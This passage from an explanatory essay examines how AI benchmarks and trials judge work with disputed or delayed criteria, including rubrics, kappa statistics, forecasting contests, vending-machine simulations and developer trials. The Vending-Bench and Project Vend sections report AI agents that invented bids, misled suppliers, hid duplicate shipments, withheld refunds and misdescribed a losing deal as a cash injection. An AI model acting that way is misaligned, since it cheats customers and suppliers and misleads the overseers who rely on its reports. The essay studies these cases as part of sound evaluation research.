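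The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about whether the experts judged the work as a paying customer would or by superficial features. Appearance did matter. Prompting GPT-5 to check its layout, formatting and accuracy, choosing the best of four attempts, and making other technical changes together raised its win rate by about 5 percentage points. Customers also want legible documents, so the gain doesn't mean that the experts were fooled.

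### What a reasonable client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether work is good enough for a client to accept and pay for, which a preference between two pieces of work doesn't show. Its 240 projects are mostly past jobs by freelancers, in fields such as architecture, product design, video and audio. The average project took a professional 29 hours and cost $633. In one project, a client wants a 3D model of her engagement ring with a differently cut stone.

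An evaluator reads the brief, opens the files, and compares the AI's work with the professional's. She then decides whether the AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Three evaluators do this independently, and the majority decides. They may take up to 20 minutes, but took 11.4 minutes on average, far less than GDPval's graders took.

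Mazeika and colleagues tell evaluators to take the client's perspective so that personal taste matters less. This reduces disagreement by settling in advance whose standard counts. It works well for an engagement ring, which has one client. It is less clear whose perspective to take on a school's reading policy, because staff, parents and pupils could each reasonably want something different.

When the benchmark opened, the best agent, Manus, completed 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Scale Labs leaderboard has since listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% (51 projects) and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% (50 projects).

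Some of the rise comes from better working conditions rather than better models. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software installed. The Center for AI Safety later allowed up to 24 hours, installed more than 30 professional applications, and added a second agent that criticises the work before submission. The later figures are probably fairer, because a freelancer would also have tools and time.

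### How much agreement is chance

Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed on 94.4% of their acceptance decisions, compared with 70.8% for GDPval's experts. But two evaluators who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance, so the higher rate may not mean that the Remote Labor Index's evaluators judged more reliably.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each judge accepts work, then

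κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose Amina and Brian each accept or reject the same 100 reading policies written by an AI system.

| | Mostly good policies | Half good policies |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 78 | 40 |
| Both reject | 2 | 40 |
| Only Amina accepts | 10 | 10 |
| Only Brian accepts | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
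| Chance agreement | 0.88² + 0.12² = 78.9% | 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% |
| Kappa | 0.05 | 0.60 |

In the first case, each judge accepts 88 policies, and they agree 80% of the time mainly because both accept nearly everything. They agree on only two of the 22 policies that at least one of them rejects. Someone who wanted to know which policies were bad would learn very little from either judge.

The Remote Labor Index had the opposite imbalance at first. Suppose each evaluator accepted 4% of the work, somewhat more than the published rates because a majority vote overrules an evaluator who accepts alone. Chance agreement would then be 0.96² + 0.04² = 92.3%, and

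κ = (0.944 − 0.923)/(1 − 0.923) ≈ 0.27.

The result is sensitive to the assumed 4%. Kappa would be 0.15 at 3.4% and 0.35 at 4.5%. Even careful evaluators could have a low kappa here, because a few disagreements lower it sharply when hardly any work is acceptable. The finding that early agents failed nearly all the projects is secure, but the 94.4% agreement is weak evidence that evaluators could agree on which few succeeded. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI systems' work became more complex. When the same evaluators compared two AI deliverables and could also call them equal, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, and chose opposite winners in 5.9% of cases.

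Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa because their verdicts are ordered, with a tie between the two preferences. A weighted version of kappa handles ordered verdicts by giving partial credit for near matches. Their agreement measure would average 56% by chance if graders used all three verdicts equally often, and 50% if they never declared a tie and split evenly between the two preferences. Under these assumptions, kappa would be between 0.34 and 0.42 for pairs of experts and between 0.23 and 0.31 for an expert and the automated grader. The 5-point gap between the two agreement rates is therefore a quarter to a third of the experts' agreement beyond chance.

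### Doctors write down what counts

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, handles disagreement about grading by having physicians write rubrics before anyone sees an answer. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians in 60 countries wrote the rubrics and helped to develop the benchmark's 5,000 health conversations. The rubrics assign positive points to good features and negative points to harmful ones. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the features it has, divided by the total of the rubric's positive points.

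In a made-up example, a parent writes that her two-year-old has had a fever since yesterday and has stopped drinking. One doctor gives 10 points for telling her to have the child seen today, 6 for asking when the child last had a wet nappy, 4 for explaining how to offer small drinks, and −8 for suggesting aspirin, which is dangerous for young children. A second doctor would swap the first two scores, giving 6 points for having the child seen and 10 for the question, so the positive points still add up to 20.

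| Reply | First doctor's score | Second doctor's score |
|---|---|---|
| Have the child seen today; offer small drinks | 14/20 = 70% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Ask about the nappy; offer small drinks | 10/20 = 50% | 14/20 = 70% |
| All the good advice, but also aspirin | 12/20 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |

The doctors agree on every fact about the replies but disagree about which is best because they chose different weights. A program applying either list would give that list's result consistently. A benchmark that publishes one list turns a contested criterion into an exact score by adopting one side's weights.

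The reply that suggests aspirin comes second on both lists, ahead of a reply with no dangerous advice, because its good points make up for the bad one. The coding benchmark FrontierCode avoids this by giving no credit to a patch that fails any requirement its maintainers consider essential. Averages across conversations can also hide danger. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

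### Two rejected research papers

It is harder to write a checklist for original research, because nobody knows beforehand what a good answer will look like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such research using "shadow evaluations". They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to graphics processors for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

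One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a tabular model no longer resemble the data it is suited to. The agents read the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Their papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

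The reviewers knew, as experts, how someone could answer the question, and their objections were about judgement. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, found its choices of method "bizarre" and said they seemed to have been made after the results were in. Viet Nguyen objected that the other agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Both found the writing very hard to follow, even though Kirgis and colleagues had already asked the agents to make it more accessible.

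The agents' own reviews caught many of these problems. Each agent could send its paper to a copy of the model that saw only the finished document and the NeurIPS review form.

| Human expert's objection | Objection in the agent's own review |
|---|---|
| The five main personality traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and the easiest possible case |
| One of the measures may be circular | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of wordiness |
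| A few failed signals don't show that all will fail | Six hand-designed statistics don't rule out an advantage |
| The paper contributes little that is new | The result largely confirms what people already believed |

The experts knew which of these flaws were fatal. The AI reviews listed the same flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, but they needed to replace the experiments. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited it in their final reports although their other reviewers were far more negative. The agents already had the right items on their checklist, so a longer one would not have helped. The items needed weights that depended on what each agent had done.

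Both papers also ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which a program could easily have checked. Because the agents broke this rule as well as failing the unclear criterion, their rejection doesn't isolate the effect of unclear criteria.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviewers knew an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a small sample, though another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways. The results also don't establish that the AI reviews were accurate, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times.

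Blind conference review would have avoided the first problem, but its outcomes depend heavily on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, in 2014 and again in 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and the second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. Each committee therefore accepted about a quarter of the papers. Chance agreement is then 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.625)/0.375, or about 0.33. That kind of variation probably doesn't explain scores as low as 2 and 1 from confident reviewers.

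### Errors and differences of opinion

Two graders can disagree because one of them has made a mistake, or because they want different things. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish these cases. Leave ties aside and suppose that GDPval's experts agree 71% of the time. One possible explanation is that every comparison has a right answer and each expert finds it independently with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability

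q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71,

which gives a q of about 0.82. The majority of three experts would be right with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) ≈ 0.91,

and a larger panel would do better still.

The other explanation is that experts make no mistakes, but in every comparison 82% of the profession prefers one piece and 18% prefers the other. Two experts chosen at random would again agree 71% of the time. A larger panel would have no errors to average out, so it would only make the majority's preference look more certain, as with the Minecraft judges who disagreed about houses.

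To tell whether graders disagree because of error or because of different values, researchers can ask them to judge the same work again after they have forgotten it. If error explains all the disagreement, Amina will agree with her own earlier verdict about 71% of the time, no more often than she agrees with Brian. If values explain all of it, she will agree with herself every time. The test misses mistakes that a grader makes consistently, so it also helps to show each grader the other's reasons. Someone who overlooked a missing page will usually change her mind when she sees that it is missing, but a governor who cares more about reading for pleasure than about decoding words may not, because her verdict doesn't rest on an oversight.

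How researchers report verdicts determines whether readers can see the difference. Suppose five teachers each judge ten pieces of advice from each of two AI advisers. Three teachers accept each piece from the first adviser. All five accept six pieces from the second, and none accepts the other four.

| | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of teachers who accept | 60% | 60% |
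| Pieces that a majority accepts | 100% | 60% |
| Pieces that everyone accepts | 0% | 60% |

Under a majority vote, the first adviser gets a perfect score even though two teachers reject each piece of its advice. If the same two teachers object every time, the advice probably suits one view of teaching and not another, but if the two vary, error is more likely. Readers can tell which is the case only if the researchers publish each grader's verdicts.

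Majority voting is still reasonable when someone needs a single decision and most of the disagreement is error, as with a freelance project that one client will accept or refuse. But it can discard information even then. When three evaluators compare two agents and each gives a different answer, the Remote Labor Index records indifference, the same result it would record if all three thought the agents equally good.

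### Meeting the list without doing the job

Rubrics make expert judgement practical to repeat, but a rubric score is only a proxy for that judgement, so a system can gain points in ways the experts would not have approved of. Mazeika and colleagues found this problem when they tried a detailed rubric for each project. Work could satisfy the rubric and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. They dropped the rubrics and asked for an overall verdict instead.

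A model usually also checks the rubric items, and it can miss what a person would catch. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens both sets of files and assesses whether a client would accept the AI's version. The center adjusted the judge on four earlier systems until the judge's acceptance rate matched the human rate of about 3%, then tried it on two newer systems.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
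|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can go wrong. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, untextured model that didn't match it. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes to notice the mismatch. The automated judge used no written rubric, and newer models may have misled it just by producing more polished work. But GPT-5.5 would have earned the points under a rubric that required only a realistic picture of the bathroom.

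Despite these failures, the automated judge ranked the systems in nearly the same order as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90, so it could help a developer compare two versions of an agent. But its estimate of how many freelance jobs an agent can do would be two to three times too high.

People also respond to appearance, so an expert's overall impression is a proxy too. With a rubric, readers can at least see what earns points. Two doctors can look at the list above and debate whether the question deserves 6 points or 10, which they couldn't do with an unexplained score. Rubrics also seem to work better when their items are facts. Brand and Burnham think it's reasonable for a model to grade APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law, because its rubrics consist of self-contained facts. In one task, the agent has to decide whether a breach exposed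 personal data as European law defines it.

A rubric is also safer for rejecting work than for accepting it. A missing floor plan is a good reason to reject a bathroom design, but a design that includes every item on the rubric may still not be good enough to accept. The Remote Labor Index also took extra care with acceptances, by checking every piece of AI work that evaluators had marked as successful.

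### Leaving disputed tasks out

Some benchmark builders would exclude most of this work. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) draws on the experience of people who wrote and reviewed tasks for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. He wants every task to have an unambiguous description and a grading program that almost certainly accepts correct solutions and detects errors. He would reject a task such as making a game more fun, because the grading is subjective.

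Bercovich offers a test for whether a task description is specific enough. Two experts read it, and each writes a program to check solutions. Any solution that passes one program should also pass the other. The reading policy would fail this test, since Amina's program might require more phonics and Brian's more time for silent reading.

Bercovich mainly argues that ambiguity creates the wrong kind of difficulty. Some task writers start with a task that a model can do and delete words from the instructions until it fails. The model then fails because it lacks a fact, so the score is little evidence of its ability. Bercovich suggests putting the disputed detail back. If a very hard task then becomes very easy, it was testing whether the agent could guess one missing sentence.

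Patwardhan and colleagues ran a similar experiment and interpreted it differently. They cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find particular data or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, and they took this as a measure of its ability to work out what a vague request requires, as professionals have to. The two interpretations differ over whether a capable person could have recovered the missing details. An accountant can find the right spreadsheet by opening a few files, so an agent that doesn't look has shown a real weakness. But if the task's writer had one of several equally good formats in mind, even a skilled person couldn't work out which.

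Bercovich's rule is sound for measuring work on which experts agree, and the broken coding tasks that OpenAI found show what happens when benchmark builders neglect it. But following the rule means leaving out any task for which competent people would write incompatible checks, so a high score can't show how an agent handles those tasks.

The rule doesn't remove human judgement either. Bercovich says that task authors learn what a checking program should accept as they go, because agents keep finding valid approaches that the author hadn't considered. In his experience, language models can't yet replace people in deciding whether a task is fair. One called a task's instructions insufficient because a test assumed that a person was less than three metres tall. When a reviewer thinks a task is underspecified and its author replies that every practitioner knows the convention, Bercovich wants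 the author to cite an authoritative source. Such a source should settle most disputes about how accountants record a lease, but none exists for questions like how two sisters should divide their mother's furniture.

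## Forecasts and field trials: outcomes that arrive late

It takes years to learn whether a reading policy will produce fifteen-year-olds who read for pleasure, whereas an expert can decide in an afternoon whether a bathroom design is good enough to build. When a result is years away, researchers can ask for predictions and wait, look for an early measure that can stand in for the final result, or put the system to work and watch what happens.

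### Scoring a prediction

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts that researchers now use for many kinds of prediction. Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability q, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is

(q − o)²,

averaged over all the questions. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

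Suppose two advisers make four predictions about the headteacher's school for the coming year.

| Prediction | Happened? | First adviser | Score | Second adviser | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading scores rise | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| The phonics teacher leaves | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Library loans rise | No | 60% | 0.36 | 95% | 0.9025 |
| A governor resigns | No | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
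| Average | | | 0.145 | | 0.228 |

Both advisers gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% in three of four forecasts. The second was more confident each time, and its one mistake lowered its score by more than its three good answers had raised it.

Under the Brier score, as under the training reward that contained a Brier term, a forecaster does best on average by reporting what she believes. If she believes p but reports q, her expected score is worse by (q − p)². A penalty equal to the plain distance between q and the outcome o would instead reward exaggeration, because a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

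### Models against superforecasters

*ForecastBench*, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, applies this kind of scoring to language models. It uses only questions whose answers are unknown when the forecasts are submitted, so a model can't have read the answers in its training data (*ForecastBench*, 2024). Some questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. Software generates the rest from databases of share prices, economic statistics, conflicts and Wikipedia pages. The leaderboard converts Brier scores to a scale on which, according to Epoch AI, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

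The human standard is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. In October 2025 they led with a score of 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that the best model trailed by 0.017 and projected that LLMs would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

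In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. Cassi AI's system, which combines several models with automated searches for current information, ranked slightly above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms.

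Failing to find a difference is weaker than showing there isn't one. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. For the other systems it was between 0.14 and 0.16. Small gaps also take many questions to detect. Suppose superforecasters state the true probability on questions that are close to even, and a model is always off by 13 points. The model's Brier score is then about 0.017 worse, the size of the earlier gap. The standard deviation of the difference on one question is about 0.13, so an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level takes

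n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.13² / 0.017² ≈ 460

independent questions that both have answered. Twenty questions about share prices in the same week are not independent.

The superforecasters and the latest models have answered none of the same questions. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it compares the two groups by adjusting scores for question difficulty. A forecaster who scores 0.10 on questions where a reference forecast scores 0.13 gets credit for beating it by 0.03, and another forecaster can earn the same credit on different questions. The comparison is fair only if the reference forecast was equally good in both periods. The institute warns that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

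Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes the same objection. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Good Judgment also criticised people for citing the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only the questions generated from databases. Models have an advantage on those questions because much of the work is looking up how often something has happened before. At the time, superforecasters still led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on questions from prediction platforms, but that lead had disappeared by July.

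### The Metaculus Cup

Contests where people and AI systems forecast the same events avoid some of this extrapolation. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters still forecast more accurately than AI. It projected that AI would overtake the platform's wider community by April and the professionals by mid-2027.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Entrants forecast, for example, whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

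A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen wrote Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) before the Cup ended. The piece compares such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests, and attributes much of the systems' success to the research they can do in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The win is good evidence that AI systems can compete with strong human forecasters, but luck plays a large part in a single tournament, and the Cup did not test the systems against a fixed panel of Metaculus's professionals.

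Betting records are harder to interpret. Hindustan Times also reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A gambler who staked everything each time at fair, even odds would need about 16 straight wins to do that, which happens about once in 65,000 attempts. On a large market, a few people should manage it by luck, and newspapers write about them. According to the same article, the company FutureSearch had made 6% on $100,000 since June, which luck could also easily produce.

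### Questions that someone can settle

Forecasting tests can handle delayed outcomes because their organisers choose questions that will eventually have clear answers. That choice leaves out much of what a headteacher wants to know. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, criticises the main tests for including questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. Such questions are easy to settle, but few people need the answers to make a decision.

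Before a forecast can be scored, someone has to pose a precise question and measure the outcome. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger wanted to know whether a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections would succeed. Because forecasters need precise questions, he asked instead whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system answered 7%, partly because nobody routinely measures colds across the whole population, so a fall of more than half might be impossible to confirm. There may therefore be no way to calculate a Brier score for the forecast in 2040. Even with perfect records, the project's donors might disagree about whether a 40% fall was a success.

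Decisions also require conditional forecasts. The headteacher wants to compare future reading scores with and without more phonics, but she can only choose one option, so forecasts about the other can't be scored. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, and that the experts its author consulted still thought them worse than superforecasters.

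Even an accurate conditional forecast can be bad advice. Suppose schools that adopt more phonics usually do so after appointing an energetic new head of English. A forecaster could correctly predict better results in those schools, and earn a good Brier score, even if the appointment caused all of the improvement. To learn what phonics does, researchers would have to choose at random which schools adopt more of it.

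Most of the evidence also concerns the near future. New systems wait 50 days to appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard, because the institute found that estimating accuracy reliably takes about that long. Forecasts are usually less accurate for more distant events. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Nobody can yet know how well today's systems predict events ten years away.

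### An early measure for a late result

Medical researchers often can't wait for the outcome they care about, so they use a surrogate, an early measure whose change they treat as evidence of a change in a later outcome. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out when this is valid. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the late outcome. The surrogate has to predict the outcome, and

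P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

In other words, once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate measurement, learning which treatment the patient received doesn't change the prediction of Y. The whole effect of the treatment has to pass through the surrogate, so a correlation between S and Y is not enough.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the standard example of how a surrogate outcome can mislead. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular heartbeats die more often than patients with few. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress irregular beats, expecting them to save lives. Researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's irregular beats, which was the surrogate outcome, then randomly assigned suitable patients to continue with it or take a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with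 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

A measure that predicts death can still mislead about whether a drug raises or lowers the death rate. Suppose 10% of patients with many irregular heartbeats die, compared with 4% of those with few, and a drug cuts the share of patients with many irregular heartbeats from 80% to 10%.

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with many irregular beats | 80% | 10% |
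| Deaths predicted from the surrogate | 8.8% | 4.6% |
| Deaths if the drug adds a separate risk of 5 points | 8.8% | 9.6% |

The surrogate predicts that the drug will nearly halve deaths. But the drug also carries a separate risk that the surrogate doesn't measure, and this risk more than cancels the benefit. In the real trial, the risk was that the drugs could trigger fatal heart rhythms.

One remedy is to predict the late outcome from several early measures. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed this in "The Surrogate Index" (2019). They build the prediction from older data in which the late outcome is known, apply it to everyone in a new experiment, and compare the predictions for the treated and untreated groups. In their test case, a job-training programme in California, employment in the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's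 effect on average employment over nine years.

For the school, suppose records of former pupils give the rule

hours of reading a week at fifteen = 0.5 + 0.02 × decoding score at six + 0.3 × library books a month.

A new policy raises the average decoding score from 60 to 70 but lowers borrowing from four books a month to three. The index falls from 2.9 hours to 2.8, whereas the decoding score alone would have predicted a gain of 0.2 hours.

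The method works only if Prentice's condition holds for the early measures taken together and the relationship in the old data also holds in the new experiment. As with any proxy, the second requirement is especially doubtful when a developer trains an AI system to raise the early measures. If the system learns to raise library loans by giving prizes for borrowing, the loans will no longer predict reading at fifteen, and no one could tell this from the old data.

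### A simulated shop

Researchers can also give a system a job and observe the results. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, began with a simulation called *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gave each model $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The model had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. A formula simulated customers' purchases, which fell as prices rose and varied with the weather and the day of the week. The score was the model's final net worth, counting cash and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

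Claude 3.5 Sonnet's net worth averaged $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended at $476 with no sales. It treated a delivery as having arrived when it hadn't, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued. The choice to score net worth rather than cash also mattered. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models finished with more cash than the original $500, because much of the models' net worth was unsold stock.

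Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* uses a stricter score than the first version, counting only the bank balance after a simulated year. GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,515. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version also has suppliers who try to cheat the model and deliveries that fail. Andon Labs added these after running real vending machines.

A bank balance is exact, but it doesn't show how the money was made. The table combines figures from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) with figures for an earlier model from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

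| Model | Average final balance | Conduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival bids, broke agreements, ignored complaints that called for refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms |

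In Vending-Bench, a model raises its balance, and so its score, when it refuses to pay a refund. In a real business, the refusal might lead to a lost customer or a court case, but perhaps only after the year had ended. The balance is therefore a surrogate for the business's long-term success, and it doesn't capture how cheating can make a business fail. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, so someone choosing between the models by balance alone would have preferred a less honest predecessor. Honesty may not explain the lower earnings, because the model also used far more reasoning and had to condense its memory more often.

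*AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark that covers several vending sites, likewise observes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. It reviews newer tests that trace gains and losses to particular actions.

### A real shop

In early 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic tried the idea in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran there for about a month under the name Claudius. People at Andon Labs stocked the fridge, and Anthropic's staff were the customers. Unlike the simulated customers, the staff could write to Claudius. They soon talked it into giving them discounts and free items, and the shop lost money.

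According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer models and better tools had largely eliminated the loss-making weeks by the end of the year, and the business had expanded to New York and London. But some of the most serious failures in either phase hardly appeared in the accounts.

| What happened | Effect on the balance |
|---|---|
| Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost | The steepest fall of the first phase |
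| It failed to take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 | None, because the profit never arrived |
| It claimed it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer | None |
| It was ready to sign a contract for onions that US law forbids | None, because a member of staff stepped in |
| It offered a colleague $10 an hour as a guard, below California's minimum wage | None, because another colleague objected |

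The balance showed whether the shop made money and when a bad purchase hurt it. It didn't reflect opportunities that Claudius didn't take or mistakes that people prevented. The final figure is therefore hard to interpret, because without help the shop might have gone bankrupt or broken the law. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines, none of which had made a meaningful profit despite regular help. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit, and described the deal as a major injection of cash.

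Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, another copy of Claude named Seymour Cash, partly to stop the discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which gave up the full sale price. Someone tracking only discounts would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The improvement between the two phases is probably real, but its cause is uncertain. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions, and the staff also grew tired of asking for discounts. A second shop running the old setup would have helped to separate these effects. Anthropic thinks that making Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering was one of the most useful changes, and that the chief executive may have been a hindrance.

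The simulation is also hard to compare with the real shop. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* compares Claude Opus 4.6's average of about $8,000 in the simulation with the results of a real kiosk at the Wall Street Journal, where AI agents went broke buying a games console, wine and a live fish. But the kiosk ran on earlier models, and its customers were journalists trying to break it. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to run the same model in the simulation and in several ordinary shops. There may soon be more places to do this. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the project grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

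### Developers who felt faster

A randomised trial supplies the comparison group that Project Vend lacked. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

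If METR had only asked the developers how much AI helped, it would have got the direction of the effect wrong. Their impressions were a poor proxy even for their own working time, which is a simple, undisputed criterion that can be measured without a long wait.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) now estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimates a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) argues against presenting the first figure as proof of an 18% gain.

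METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed were withholding tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged people from joining.

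Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI would save 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, an average saving of

(60 × 5% + 40 × 50%)/100 = 23%.

If she submits only 20 of the 40 tasks where AI helps most, the measured average saving will be about 16%. If she holds back all 40, it will be 5%. Randomisation makes the comparison fair among the submitted tasks, but it can't correct for her choice of which tasks to submit.

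An outside reanalysis gives this explanation some support. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% over the whole sample and 12% on tasks that the developers had predicted would go much faster with AI. If the missing tasks are like the second group, leaving them out lowers the estimated overall speedup.

Measuring time had also become harder. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so it was unclear which minutes to count. Some left tasks unfinished when METR didn't allow AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others reported that code quality differed between the two conditions. A developer who finishes sooner but leaves code that is hard to change may lose more time later than they saved, so even a perfect measurement of speed would only be a proxy for productivity.

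METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, tasks that it sets itself, and records of how developers use AI. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would probably drive away even more of those who dislike working without AI.

### Systems replaced before the results arrive

Even a well-run trial takes time, and AI companies replace their models quickly. METR collected its first data between February and June 2025. When it published the update in February 2026, it believed developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier, but it couldn't measure how much more. Claudius ran on three successive models during 2025. If the headteacher takes an AI system's advice this year, her pupils won't turn fifteen until about a decade after that system was new.

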